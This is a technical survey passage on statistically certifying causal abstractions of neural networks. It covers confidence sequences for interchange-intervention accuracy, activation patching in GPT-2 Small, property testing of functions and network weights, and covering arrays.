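At p = 0.5 no reduction comes close to 90%. At p = 0.1 several pass, and the number of tests each needs depends mostly on how far its true rate is above the threshold. Variance-based pruning with 256 units certifies in 64 tests, the minimum for this testing method, so its first 64 tests must all have agreed. Certifying 95% takes 252 tests for the same reduction and 342 for affine replacement with 256 units.

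Close to the threshold, the number of tests needed varies a lot from run to run. Variance-based pruning with 128 units took 4,725 tests in the main experiment. When Asiaee repeated this with five random seeds, the median was 1,217.

Hard pruning never certifies. It scores about 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits, even at p = 0.1 with 384 of the 512 units kept. Keeping 384 units chosen at random scores 98.8% at the same p. This suggests a problem with how hard pruning was done here, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the network needs the removed units.

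### How the verdict depends on the swap probability

In this experiment, the choice of p matters more than any error the statistics can correct. With the same network and the same 256 retained units, variance-based pruning has an IIA of 99.0% at p = 0.1 and 68.9% at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, a test changes about 26 of the 256 units, and the network mostly still processes the first image. At p = 0.5, it changes about 128, and the result is a mixture of two images.

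Such mixtures probably lead the network to give two digits nearly equal scores, so a small difference between the full and the reduced network can change the answer. Asiaee's earlier *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that two networks choose the same class whenever their output scores differ by less than half the gap between the top class and the runner-up. When that gap is close to zero, the result guarantees agreement only if the scores are almost identical.

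The result can also depend on how disagreement is measured. Asiaee compared the share of differing answers with two graded measures of how far apart the outputs are. At p = 0.2 and below, all three scores were between 94% and 99%, and their confidence sequences overlapped. At p = 0.5, the share of matching answers was 67.4%, while a score based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 57.8%. The confidence sequences for these two scores did not overlap, so more testing would not have reconciled them.

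Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe. Which one matters depends on what people will use the high-level model for. p = 0.1 may be a fair test for predicting what happens when someone changes a few units. But the results at p = 0.5 are evidence against the claim that the retained units carry the network's computation in any combination.

### Steering toward suspected failures

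A researcher who has found a failure naturally wants to test similar interventions. Doing so raises the observed failure rate, and a plain average would then overstate the true one. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let Π be the declared intervention distribution and q̃ a proposal that favors suspicious interventions. The researcher draws each test from the mixture

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q$$

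and multiplies its score by the weight w = Π/q, where Π and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to that intervention. Here α is the share of tests that come from the proposal. The researcher may revise the proposal after every test, as long as each revision comes before the next result. Because the mixture always contains (1 − α)Π, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

In the first conjunction network, for example, all six failures are among the eight interventions where the correct output is "true". Suppose the researcher draws half of the tests from those eight and half from the whole set of 32. Results from the eight then get a weight of 0.4, and results from the other 24 get a weight of 2. Failures occur in 46.9% of tests instead of 18.75%, but each has a weight of 0.4, so the weighted average is still 0.469 × 0.4 = 18.75%. Five tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing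 at least one failure, compared with 15 without steering.

Steering helps much less when the goal is to certify a good model. An agreement scores zero whatever its weight, so passing a hard test counts for no more than passing an easy one. The betting method must also divide every weighted score by the largest possible weight to keep it between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, this division lowers a disagreement rate of 10% to 7%. Each agreement then multiplies the capital by 1.035 instead of 1.05, so reaching 20 takes 88 tests instead of 62.

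In the measured runs, steering required even more tests. Certifying variance-based pruning with 256 units took 131 tests with steering and 64 without. In a separate series of runs, the median rose from 64 tests at α = 0 to 255 at α = 0.7.

Asiaee's method omits two more refined ways to use the weights. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, add a second bet that uses the fact that the weights must average 1. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes a version that doesn't require knowing the largest weight.

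Asiaee writes that steering is more useful for finding failures than for certifying models with a high IIA. His comparison gives only weak evidence that steering helps find failures. He ran five seeds each with random sampling, a fixed proposal that favors units with large outgoing weights, and a proposal updated from past failures. The table gives the median number of tests.

| Task | Random | Fixed proposal | Updated proposal |
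|---|---|---|---|
| Show that IIA is below 70% (true value about 55%) | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that IIA is at least 90% (true value about 92%) | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Random sampling had the lowest median on both tasks, although the updated proposal was faster on three of the five seeds in the first. The first task is a poor test of steering. It measures how quickly a researcher can show that the average is low, which is different from finding a first counterexample. Nearly half of all random tests also fail there, so failures are easy to find without steering. Steering should help most when failures are rare and concentrated in a region the researcher can guess, and neither task tests that case.

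Work on evaluating language models has also produced mixed results. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that choosing benchmark questions uniformly at random sometimes beat adaptive rules. One reason is that giving some questions a very small probability creates large weights, which force the gambler to make small bets. For a single target, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends sampling directly from the target distribution as the baseline that any more elaborate design should have to beat.

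By contrast, *CELEUS* (2026) reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than competing methods. It predicts every test's result in advance and uses the tests it runs to correct those predictions. An agreement on a test that looked likely to fail is therefore informative. A fast predictor of which swaps will fail might do the same for interchange interventions, but it would have to be accurate enough to outweigh the drawbacks of using weights.

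### Do the intervals hold up?

Asiaee checked his intervals on one reduction of the digit classifier, with 500 runs of up to 2,000 tests for each combination of settings. He first estimated the true disagreement rate from 100,000 random tests, then counted how often the interval contained that rate when a run stopped. The hardest setting was aggressive peeking, in which he looked at the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance.

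The paper summarizes the coverage of the betting intervals as 0.930 to 1.000. The lower figure comes from runs with a nominal level of 90%, so it exceeds its target even though it is below the usual 95%.

| Nominal coverage | Random sampling | Steered, α = 0.3 | Aggressive peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% |

Every entry is above its nominal level. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true rate in every run, which is another sign that they are wider than necessary.

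This protection covers only the timing and choice of tests. The proof assumes that every test uses newly drawn inputs, so the protection doesn't extend to many pairs built from a small pool. *CELEUS* addresses a related problem by splitting δ in two. One part covers the error in estimating the average over a fixed pool, and the other covers the difference between the pool and the population it came from. The margin for that difference depends on the size of the pool, and further testing within the pool cannot reduce it.

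### Component effects in GPT-2 Small

Asiaee applied the same method to GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The scores measure how much of the network's normal behavior returns when a researcher restores a few of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. They are not IIAs, because this experiment has no high-level model to compare the network with.

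The network first runs on a corrupted prompt. The researcher then repeats that run with the chosen heads set to the activations they had on the clean prompt. If g is the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one, the recovery score is

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. If g is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.8 after patching, the score is 3.8/4 = 95%. An average of 97% therefore means that patching restores 97% of the gap on average. It doesn't mean that 97% of the answers match. The clipping also hides any overshoot, since a patch that pushes g beyond its clean value still scores 100%.

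| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 90%, betting | Tests to certify 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

With Hoeffding sequences, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests to certify 90%, and no circuit certified 95% within the limit of 2,000. After 2,000 tests, the margins were about 0.5 points with betting sequences and about 7 with Hoeffding sequences. Three heads score nearly as well as 13 on this measure.

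Researchers who monitor tests on many components and report the best need to correct for both monitoring and selection. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combines the two corrections. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into many separate features, and Khera tests whether removing a feature changes the network's behavior. Each feature gets its own betting game, and the capital it must reach depends on how many features pass. With 89 candidates and a permitted false discovery rate of 5%, a feature must reach 89/0.05 = 1,780 if it is the only one to pass, but only 297 if six pass. On the same name task in GPT-2 Small, six of the 89 features passed, and five of them have published interpretations that fit the task. Limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported, is a weaker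 guarantee than limiting the chance of any false finding to δ.

### Estimation and identification

Asiaee separates estimation from identification. Estimation means finding the average score under a declared intervention distribution, which his method does with a known error rate. Identification means determining whether the proposed high-level model captures the causal structure the researcher cares about, and he states that his method does not settle this. The method also cannot show that the chosen score measures the right thing.

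For example, in his own results, one "reduction" keeps all 512 units, so the high-level model is the layer itself. Its IIA is 100% and it certifies 90% in the minimum of 64 tests, but it doesn't explain anything about how the network recognizes digits.

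## Property testing of functions and of network weights

Planned samples and betting both test one high-level model at a time. Researchers often start with a looser claim, for example that some activations hold the parity of a few unknown input bits. Testing every candidate separately would take many interventions. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how to check such claims by inspecting only a small part of a large object, such as a function or graph.

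### Testers and distance

A property is a set of objects, such as all linear functions. A function's distance from the property is the share of inputs on which its output would have to change before it belonged to the set. Goldreich, in *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, defines a tester as a randomized algorithm that

- accepts every function that has the property with probability at least 2/3;
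- rejects every function that is far from the property, meaning at a distance above ε, with probability at least 2/3.

Repeating the test and taking the majority answer raises both probabilities. The test may give either answer for a function that lacks the property but lies within ε of it. This leeway reduces the number of values the test must read, because telling a function that has the property from one with a single wrong value could require reading every value.

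A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects a function that has the property. Any rejection is then proof of a violation.

### Three queries for linearity

The standard example is Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's 1990 test of whether a function that takes n bits and returns one bit is linear. Such a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function returns the parity of some fixed subset of its input bits, so there are 2ⁿ linear functions.

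Learning which linear function a network computes takes n queries. *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that the values on the n inputs with a single 1 determine the whole function. Fewer queries are not enough, because each answer is one bit and there are 2ⁿ linear functions.

Testing whether the function is linear at all takes rounds of three queries:

1. draw two inputs x and y at random;
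2. query f at x, y and x + y;
3. accept the round if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A linear function always passes, so the test has one-sided error. The logical AND of two bits is not linear, but it differs from the constant "false", which is linear, on only one of four inputs, so its distance from linearity is 1/4. Six of the 16 ordered pairs (x, y) fail the check, so each round rejects AND with probability 37.5%.

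According to Goldreich's *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (2016), a round rejects any binary function at distance d with probability at least 3d − 6d², for d up to 5/16. Conjunction meets this bound exactly. At larger distances the probability stays above 35%. Ruling out a distance of 1% with δ = 0.05 therefore takes 101 rounds, or 303 queries, regardless of the number of input bits. Raskhodnikova's *Sublinear Algorithms* gives the number of queries as order 1/ε. Moshkovitz notes that two queries per round would not work, because some functions that are far from linear agree with some linear function on any given pair of inputs.

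Goldreich proves that a function which passes most rounds must be close to a single linear function by constructing that linear function. Let ρ be the probability that a round rejects f, and suppose ρ < 1/6. For a given x, each y gives f(x + y) − f(y) as an estimate of the value at x. Let φ(x) be the most frequent estimate.

1. φ differs from f on at most a share 2ρ of inputs. Where they differ, at least half of the estimates contradict f, and only a share ρ of all estimates do so.
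2. At every x, without exception, at least a share 1 − 2ρ of the estimates equal φ(x). Two random estimates at x can differ only if at least one of two random linearity checks fails.
3. φ is linear. For any x and y, a random r gives estimates of φ(x), φ(y) and φ(x + y) that add up correctly by construction. All three are the most frequent ones with probability at least 1 − 6ρ, which is above zero, so φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y).

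### From functions to interventions

Once a researcher has fixed the alignment map, interchange interventions also define a function that maps a base, a source and a target variable to the network's output after the swap. The high-level model defines another function of the same inputs. Checking whether the two functions are equal is identity testing, which is property testing for a set with one member. The distance between them is the rate at which they disagree. The zero-failure rule is a one-sided tester for this problem and needs on the order of 1/ε interventions. It works under any intervention distribution the researcher can sample from.

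Linearity testing is useful when the high-level model is only partly specified. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of activations holds the parity of some subset of the source input's n bits, and that the network's output flips whenever that parity flips. Fix one base input and let g(s) be the output after replacing those activations with their values on source s. If any of the 2ⁿ candidate models is right, g is a parity plus a constant, and g(0) gives the constant. The researcher can run the linearity test on g(s) − g(0), which takes 304 interventions for ε = 1% and δ = 0.05.

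For 1,000 input bits, the alternatives are as follows:

| Method | Interventions | What it establishes, if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity test | 304 | some parity fits, for this base |
| Learn the subset from chosen sources, then test it on random ones | 1,300 | which parity fits, for this base |
| Test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates on the same random sources, with the Bonferroni correction | about 69,000 | which parity fits, for this base |

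Skipping the learning step saves about three quarters of the interventions with 1,000 bits and more than 99% with 100,000 bits. The linearity test is therefore a good screen, because the learning step is unnecessary if no parity fits.

The test needs fewer interventions because every member of the family satisfies an algebraic identity and because the tester can choose s, s′ and s + s′ as sources. Neither condition holds for most claims about language models. Adding two sentences bit by bit does not produce a third sentence, and distributed alignment search explores all rotations of a layer, a family with no obvious identity to check.

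Without such structure, the general method needs far more samples. Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, puts the number at order log(K)/ε for a family of K functions, the same growth as with the Bonferroni correction. *Submodularity Is Barely Testable* (2026) proves that every tester for submodularity needs a number of queries exponential in √n. Submodular functions have diminishing returns, meaning that adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one.

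*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) ran property testers on the functions that real transformers compute, to estimate how many input bits interact at once. With that number capped at five, the test finished in a few minutes and usually accepted a number at or below the true one. The tests used only the transformers' outputs and didn't intervene on activations.

### When the distribution is unknown

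The linearity test measures distance under the uniform distribution, in which every input is equally likely. In the distribution-free setting, the tester doesn't know the distribution but can sample from it and query the function on any input. Its guarantee must hold whatever the distribution is. This setting is closer to the situation of someone who wants to make a claim about real prompts.

In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) add an intermediate model that they call distribution-robust. In this model, the tester may abstain only if the distribution is not the one it was designed for, and it must avoid wrong answers under every distribution. Their comparison shows how much harder testing can be when the distribution is unknown. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and entries containing n or k also omit the dependence on ε.

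| Family | Uniform distribution | Distribution-robust | Distribution-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of any subset of bits or their negations | 1/ε | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| Decision lists (chains of if–else rules on single bits) | 1/ε | 1/ε | between n^(1/2) and n^(11/12) |
| Unions of k intervals | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | at least k^(1/2) |
| Monotone functions (switching an input on never switches the output off) | n^(1/2) | exponential in at least n^(1/4) | exponential in n |

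The entries for intervals and monotone functions are for testers that choose all their queries in advance.

A tester for conjunctions that may abstain is as efficient as one that trusts its assumption. Testing monotone functions, however, becomes exponentially harder if the tester must even detect that the assumption fails. Checking the assumption separately doesn't avoid this difficulty, because testing whether a distribution over n bits is uniform takes a number of samples exponential in n.

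Identity testing avoids this problem because it needs only random samples. A researcher who can state one complete high-level model therefore gets a guarantee under an unknown prompt distribution with the same 299 tests. If the researcher has only a family of models, the number of tests needed may grow with the length of the input.

### Tolerating a few failures

A standard tester guarantees acceptance only for perfect objects, but networks rarely have an IIA of 100%. A network with a disagreement rate of 0.5%, half the rate the researcher wants to rule out, passes the 299-test rule only 22% of the time.

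A tolerant tester accepts everything within a distance ε′ of the property and rejects everything beyond a larger distance ε. For a single high-level model, the tester counts failures and compares the count with a threshold. To separate a disagreement rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of error each way, a researcher needs about 1,570 random tests and accepts the model if at most 22 fail. The zero-failure rule rules out a 2% rate with 149 tests, so tolerance requires about ten times as many tests. That is about three times the size of the test set in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

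The price depends mainly on the gap between the two rates:

| Accept at or below | Reject at or above | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 15,700 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 112,000 |

One-sided error is impractical here. A tester that must always accept a 1% disagreement rate cannot reject until it has seen failures on more than 1% of all possible interventions, which is more than a million failures among 10⁸ pairs of inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar obstacle when one party tries to convince another that a score has an exact value. If a true claim must always pass, the two parties together have to query a number of items proportional to the size of the test set.

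For families of models, tolerance can increase the number of queries by much more than a factor of ten. Goldreich describes a property that a standard tester can check with a number of queries independent of n, while every tolerant tester needs a number that grows as a power of n. *Testing Implies Distance Estimation with Polynomial Loss* (2026) shows that the increase is more limited for graphs, where estimating the distance from a property takes at most polynomially more queries than testing for the property.

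The graph result might be relevant to interchange interventions, because *Bucketing the Good Apples* represents their results as a graph. Each input is a node, and an edge joins two inputs if swaps between them agree with the high-level model for every variable. The paper looks for groups of inputs on which the model holds without exception, rather than allowing some failures across all inputs. A tester could look for evidence of such a group without first mapping the whole graph.

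### Reading weights instead of outputs

All of these testers treat the network as a black box or can intervene at only a few places in it. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, instead test the network by reading individual weights.

Their basic network has n input bits, m hidden units and one output. All weights lie between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The network then adds up the weighted hidden values and outputs 1 if this raw output is above zero, and 0 otherwise:

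$$f(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad w^{T}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) > 0$$

A is the table of nm weights from inputs to hidden units, and w lists the m weights from hidden units to the output.

The paper defines distance using a share η of weights and a share γ of inputs (which it calls ε and δ). A network is close to computing a target function if changing at most a share η of the weights in each layer can give a network that differs from the target on at most a share γ of inputs, and far otherwise. Only the number of changed weights matters, so moving a weight from 0.45 to 0.50 counts the same as moving it from −1 to 1.

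The main result concerns the simplest target, the function that is always 0. Czumaj and Sohler give a tester that makes an error with probability at most δ in each direction and reads

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln^2(1/(\eta\delta))}{\eta^6}\right)$$

weights. Neither n nor m appears, so the number stays the same however large the network is. The result holds for η between 1/m and 1/2 and for any γ of at least e^(−n/16), which is tiny for large n. The same cost applies to the OR function, which outputs 1 unless every input is 0.

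The tester works on a small random part of the network:

1. pick s input nodes and t hidden units at random;
2. read the weights between them, and the t weights from those units to the output;
3. scale the small network's raw output up by nm/(st), to make it comparable with the full network's;
4. subtract a safety margin of ηnm/16;
5. reject if any setting of the s inputs gives a result above zero, and accept otherwise.

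### Why a small part of the network is enough

The proof first shows that a network far from computing 0 must have an input with a raw output above ηnm/8. Suppose it had none. If fewer than about ηm hidden units have positive weights to the output, setting those weights to zero makes the network output 0, so it was close to computing 0. Otherwise, take ηm of these units, set their weights to the output to −1, and set all their incoming weights to 1. Each unit previously added zero or more to the raw output and now subtracts the number of ones in the input, which is more than n/4 for all but a share e^(−n/16) of inputs. Outside that share, the raw output drops by at least ηnm/8, to zero or below. Changing a share η of the weights has therefore made the network compute 0 on almost all inputs, so it was close in this case too.

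Next, the proof must show that the sample preserves the large value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the scaled output of the small network on this one input is within ηnm/16 of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. When this holds, the scaled output is still above ηnm/16, which exceeds the safety margin, so the tester rejects.

The tester must also accept a network that computes 0. This is harder, because a false alarm on any of the 2ˢ settings of the sampled inputs would lead to a rejection. Czumaj and Sohler first fix which inputs are sampled and set all the others to 0. Each setting is then an input to the full network, whose raw output on it is at most zero. The only remaining randomness is the choice of hidden units. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm on one setting, and summing these bounds covers all 2ˢ settings. This requires t to grow in proportion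 to s/η², but t doesn't depend on n, because the proof only has to cover settings of the sampled inputs.

Czumaj and Sohler extend the result to any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers, if the layers are wide enough. The number of weights read grows as η^(−8ℓ), so at η = 10% each additional layer multiplies it by 100 million. They also cover networks with several outputs, testing whether each output is constant. If a family consists of K given functions and every function that can be made from one of them by changing outputs from 0 to 1, the number of weights read in the basic network grows only with the logarithm of K.

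The sample sizes in the paper are independent of network size but very large. At η = 10% and δ = 5%, they come to about 560 million inputs and 57 trillion hidden units, or 3 × 10²² weights. Czumaj and Sohler did not optimize their constants, but even the smallest samples that satisfy the inequalities in their proof contain more than 10¹⁸ weights. The tester must then search all 2ˢ settings of the sampled inputs. Interpretability researchers already have every weight on disk, so reading fewer weights saves them little work.

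### What sampling outputs would miss

Czumaj and Sohler compare their tester with the usual approach of running the network on random inputs. They build a network with two groups of inputs, the second twice as large as the first. The network outputs 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. On a random input, the second group usually contains about twice as many ones as the first, so the output is almost always 0.

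With 300,000 inputs and η = 1/90,000, for example, the groups contain 10,000 and 20,000 inputs. A random setting of the inputs then produces a 1 with probability at most e^(−1250), so no feasible amount of sampling would find such a setting. The weight tester still rejects the network with high probability, because making the network output 0 on those rare settings requires changing many weights.

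This advantage depends on setting γ extremely low. A researcher who only wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 1% would be right to pass this network. The weight tester better suits someone who worries about what a network could do on very rare inputs.

The opposite error is also possible. A network in which every weight is 0.01 outputs 1 on every input except all zeros, so it disagrees with the constant-zero function almost everywhere. But its raw output never exceeds 0.0001·nm, while the safety margin at η = 10% is 0.00625·nm, so the tester always accepts it. Accepting it is correct under the definition, since changing 10% of the weights would make the output 0 on nearly all inputs. Acceptance is therefore evidence that a few changes would make the network match the target, but it puts no upper limit on the current disagreement rate.

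Another theorem in the paper shows how loose this notion of closeness can be. Every network with one hidden layer is close to the constant-zero function or to OR if η is at least as large as both 1/m and 2√(ln(2/γ)/n). With 10,000 inputs, at least 22 hidden units and γ = 1%, changing 4.6% of the weights is enough. Both functions are monotone, so a tester for monotone functions can then accept every such network without reading anything.

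### Where cheap testing ends

Small changes to the problem remove the constant cost.

Deciding exactly whether a network computes the constant-zero function is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless every problem in NP has one. Czumaj and Sohler show this for networks with only three hidden units. Given a list of whole numbers, they build a network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when the list can be split into two groups with the same sum. Two units penalize any difference between the sums, and the third adds a bonus too small to offset that penalty. Without the ReLU, checking the signs of n numbers would be enough to decide whether the function is constantly zero.

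A one-sided tester, which must never reject a network that computes 0, has to read order m weights. After it has read m/4 weights, the unread ones could still have values that make the network compute 0, so it has to accept. Czumaj and Sohler's one-sided tester reads order m·ln(m)/η² weights. It samples the inputs but keeps every hidden unit, so any positive output it finds shows that the network does not compute 0.

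In the distribution-free setting, every tester needs order n^(1−1/k) queries, for any constant k. In the construction for k = 2, the inputs form secret pairs, and the distribution only produces inputs in which exactly one pair is switched on. Half of the hidden units push the output up and half push it down. For the units that push up, the weights from the inputs are 1 or −1 at random. In the harmless version these weights are independent, and an active pair adds 0.5 per unit on average. In the harmful version both inputs in a pair have the same weight, which raises the average to 1 because the ReLU removes the negative totals. The units that push down subtract about 0.56 in either version, so the output is 0 in the harmless version and 1 in the harmful one. A tester cannot distinguish the two versions until it reads the weights from both inputs in a pair, and finding a pair takes order √n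 queries. Samples from the distribution hardly help, since the tester reads their bits one at a time and almost all of the bits are 0.

### From testing for zero to testing a high-level model

Testing for zero is less narrow than it looks. Two functions f and g are equal exactly when

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f-g) + \mathrm{ReLU}(g-f)$$

is zero on every input, as Czumaj and Sohler point out. If f is 1 where g is 0, the first term is 1, and in the reverse case the second term is. So if g is a high-level model written as a small ReLU network, equality with f becomes a claim that a larger combined network computes 0.

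The same construction can in principle express interchange interventions. One copy of the network's lower layers receives the base input, and a second copy receives the source input. The upper layers take the activations aligned with a given high-level variable from the source copy and all other activations from the base copy. Together, these layers form a single feedforward network whose input is a base and a source. The high-level model's swap can be built in the same way and combined with this network. The combined network outputs 0 on every input exactly when the high-level model agrees with the original network on every interchange intervention for that variable.

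This construction does not yet give a working tester, for three reasons. The definition of distance counts changes anywhere in the combined network, including the high-level model and the part that compares it with the original network. It also lets the two copies of the lower layers change separately, although they share the same weights in the real network. Finally, a high-level model with ten units would almost never appear in a random sample from a layer of thousands, so the small network would usually omit the model being tested.

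The theorems also cover only fully connected networks with binary inputs and no bias terms, and measure errors under the uniform distribution. A transformer's attention heads multiply activations together, which these networks cannot do. Czumaj and Sohler list tolerant testing and real-valued inputs as open problems, and a tester for language models would need both. As of early December 2026, no published follow-up appears to have closed this gap.

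## Covering every mechanism and every combination of values

The linearity test needs only 304 interventions because every linear function satisfies the same identity. Knowing the causal graph can also reduce the number of interventions. If the network computes the same variables as the high-level model, each from the same other variables, a researcher can check the rule for each variable separately instead of testing every combination of interventions.

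### Checking each rule separately

Suppose a high-level model has 100 binary variables, and a rule computes each one from two binary parents, which are other variables or inputs. An intervention can leave each variable free or set it to 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible interventions. But each rule has only four entries, one for each setting of its two parents, so the 100 rules have 400 entries in total.

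Checking the 400 entries is enough if each variable in the network depends only on its parents. Under any intervention, the two models can be compared one variable at a time, in the order they compute them. Variables set by the intervention have the same value in both models. Every other variable has parents that already match, and the researcher has checked its rule for those parent values, so it matches too. The models therefore match on every variable under all 5 × 10⁴⁷ interventions, with no probability of error.

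One intervention can check many entries at once. It checks an entry if it sets both parents to the right values and leaves the child free. If each variable is free with probability 1/2, and otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1, this happens with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. The chance that t random interventions miss any of the 400 entries is at most

$$400 \times \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{t}$$

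which falls below 5% at t = 284. The saving over 400 separate checks is modest, but the number of interventions grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. A million variables have four million entries, and 574 random interventions cover them all with 95% probability.

Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions*, call such a set a covering intervention set. They leave each variable free with probability 1/(d + 1), where d is the largest number of parents. For two parents this raises the chance of covering an entry to 1/27 and lowers the number of interventions from 284 to 239. More parents make covering much harder:

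| Parents per variable | Entries for 100 variables | Random interventions for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 239 |
| 3 | 800 | 730 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 5,282 |
| 10 | 102,400 | about 425,000 |

With five or more parents, checking the entries one at a time would take fewer interventions than this random design, at least for 100 variables. A researcher who knows the graph can check whether a set of interventions covers every entry before running it, and redraw the set if it doesn't. The 5% is then used only for planning and adds nothing to δ.

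### When the rules involve chance

Acharya and colleagues study rules that may involve chance. In one of their examples, an engineer has simulated a circuit, built it, and wants to know whether it behaves like the simulation. The engineer knows the layout, can hold some voltages fixed, and can measure the others.

In their paper, the distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event under any single intervention. A guarantee about this distance holds for every intervention, so it doesn't depend on an intervention distribution. If no variable has many parents and hidden common causes link only small groups of variables, O(log n) interventions on n variables are enough to tell an identical model from one that is more than ε away. The test is right with probability at least 2/3 in each case. Each intervention takes about n/ε² samples,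 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 variables and ε = 10%, that is on the order of 10,000 samples per intervention.

When rules involve chance, a finite sample cannot show that two of them are exactly equal. The proof therefore has to limit how far many small differences can add up. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q:

$$H^2(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

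The sum is the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same outcome. Without hidden common causes, the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that for every variable and every setting of its parents, the squared distance between the two rules is at most γ, so their overlap is at least 1 − γ.
2. Under any intervention, add the free variables one at a time, parents first. Each one multiplies the overlap of the joint distributions by at least 1 − γ.
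3. After at most n variables, the overlap is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ, so the squared distance between the full models is at most 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ ≤ nγ.

The probability of any event differs by at most √(2H²), so checking every rule to within γ = ε²/(2n) guarantees a difference of at most ε under every intervention.

The proof could have used differences in probability directly, since they also add up across variables, but each rule would then have to be accurate to within ε/n. That takes on the order of n²/ε² samples per intervention, which for the 100 variables is a million instead of 10,000.

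Hidden common causes greatly increase the number of interventions the test needs, because it must check the variables they link as a group. Suppose the 100 variables, with two parents each, form linked pairs. Each pair has four parents and 16 parent settings, and covering them all takes about 7,050 random interventions. With linked groups of five, it takes about 185 million.

Acharya and colleagues also show that comparing two unknown models requires at least order log n interventions on some graphs, even if the tester takes unlimited samples and chooses each intervention after seeing the earlier results. Suppose a variable is a fair coin toss at every setting of its parents except one, where it is always 0 in one model and always 1 in the other. A tester who never tries that setting cannot tell the models apart. If every pair of ten binary variables has a child of its own, the tester has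 to produce all four combinations of values for all 45 pairs.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a list of tests that does this efficiently. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, define it as a table with one row per test and one column per variable, in which any t columns together show every possible combination of t values. For ten binary variables and t = 2, six rows are enough:

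| Test | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 | V8 | V9 | V10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives every pair the combination (0,0). In the other five rows, each variable is 1 in a different set of three rows. Any two of these sets share a row, which gives (1,1), and each has a row that the other lacks, which gives (1,0) and (0,1).

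Five rows are too few. N rows can serve at most

$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}$$

binary variables, which is four for N = 5 and ten for N = 6. By the same rule, 100 variables need ten rows and 1,000 need 14. Rows filled in at random would need 29 tests to cover all pairs of ten variables with 95% probability.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Slides from NASA give an array that covers every combination of values for any three of ten binary variables in 13 tests, whereas testing every combination of all ten takes 1,024. Leaving a few combinations uncovered can save many tests. For sets of four among 1,000 binary variables, a simple bound from Sarkar and colleagues gives 422 tests for full coverage. About 107 tests are enough to cover 99% of the sets completely, however many variables there are.

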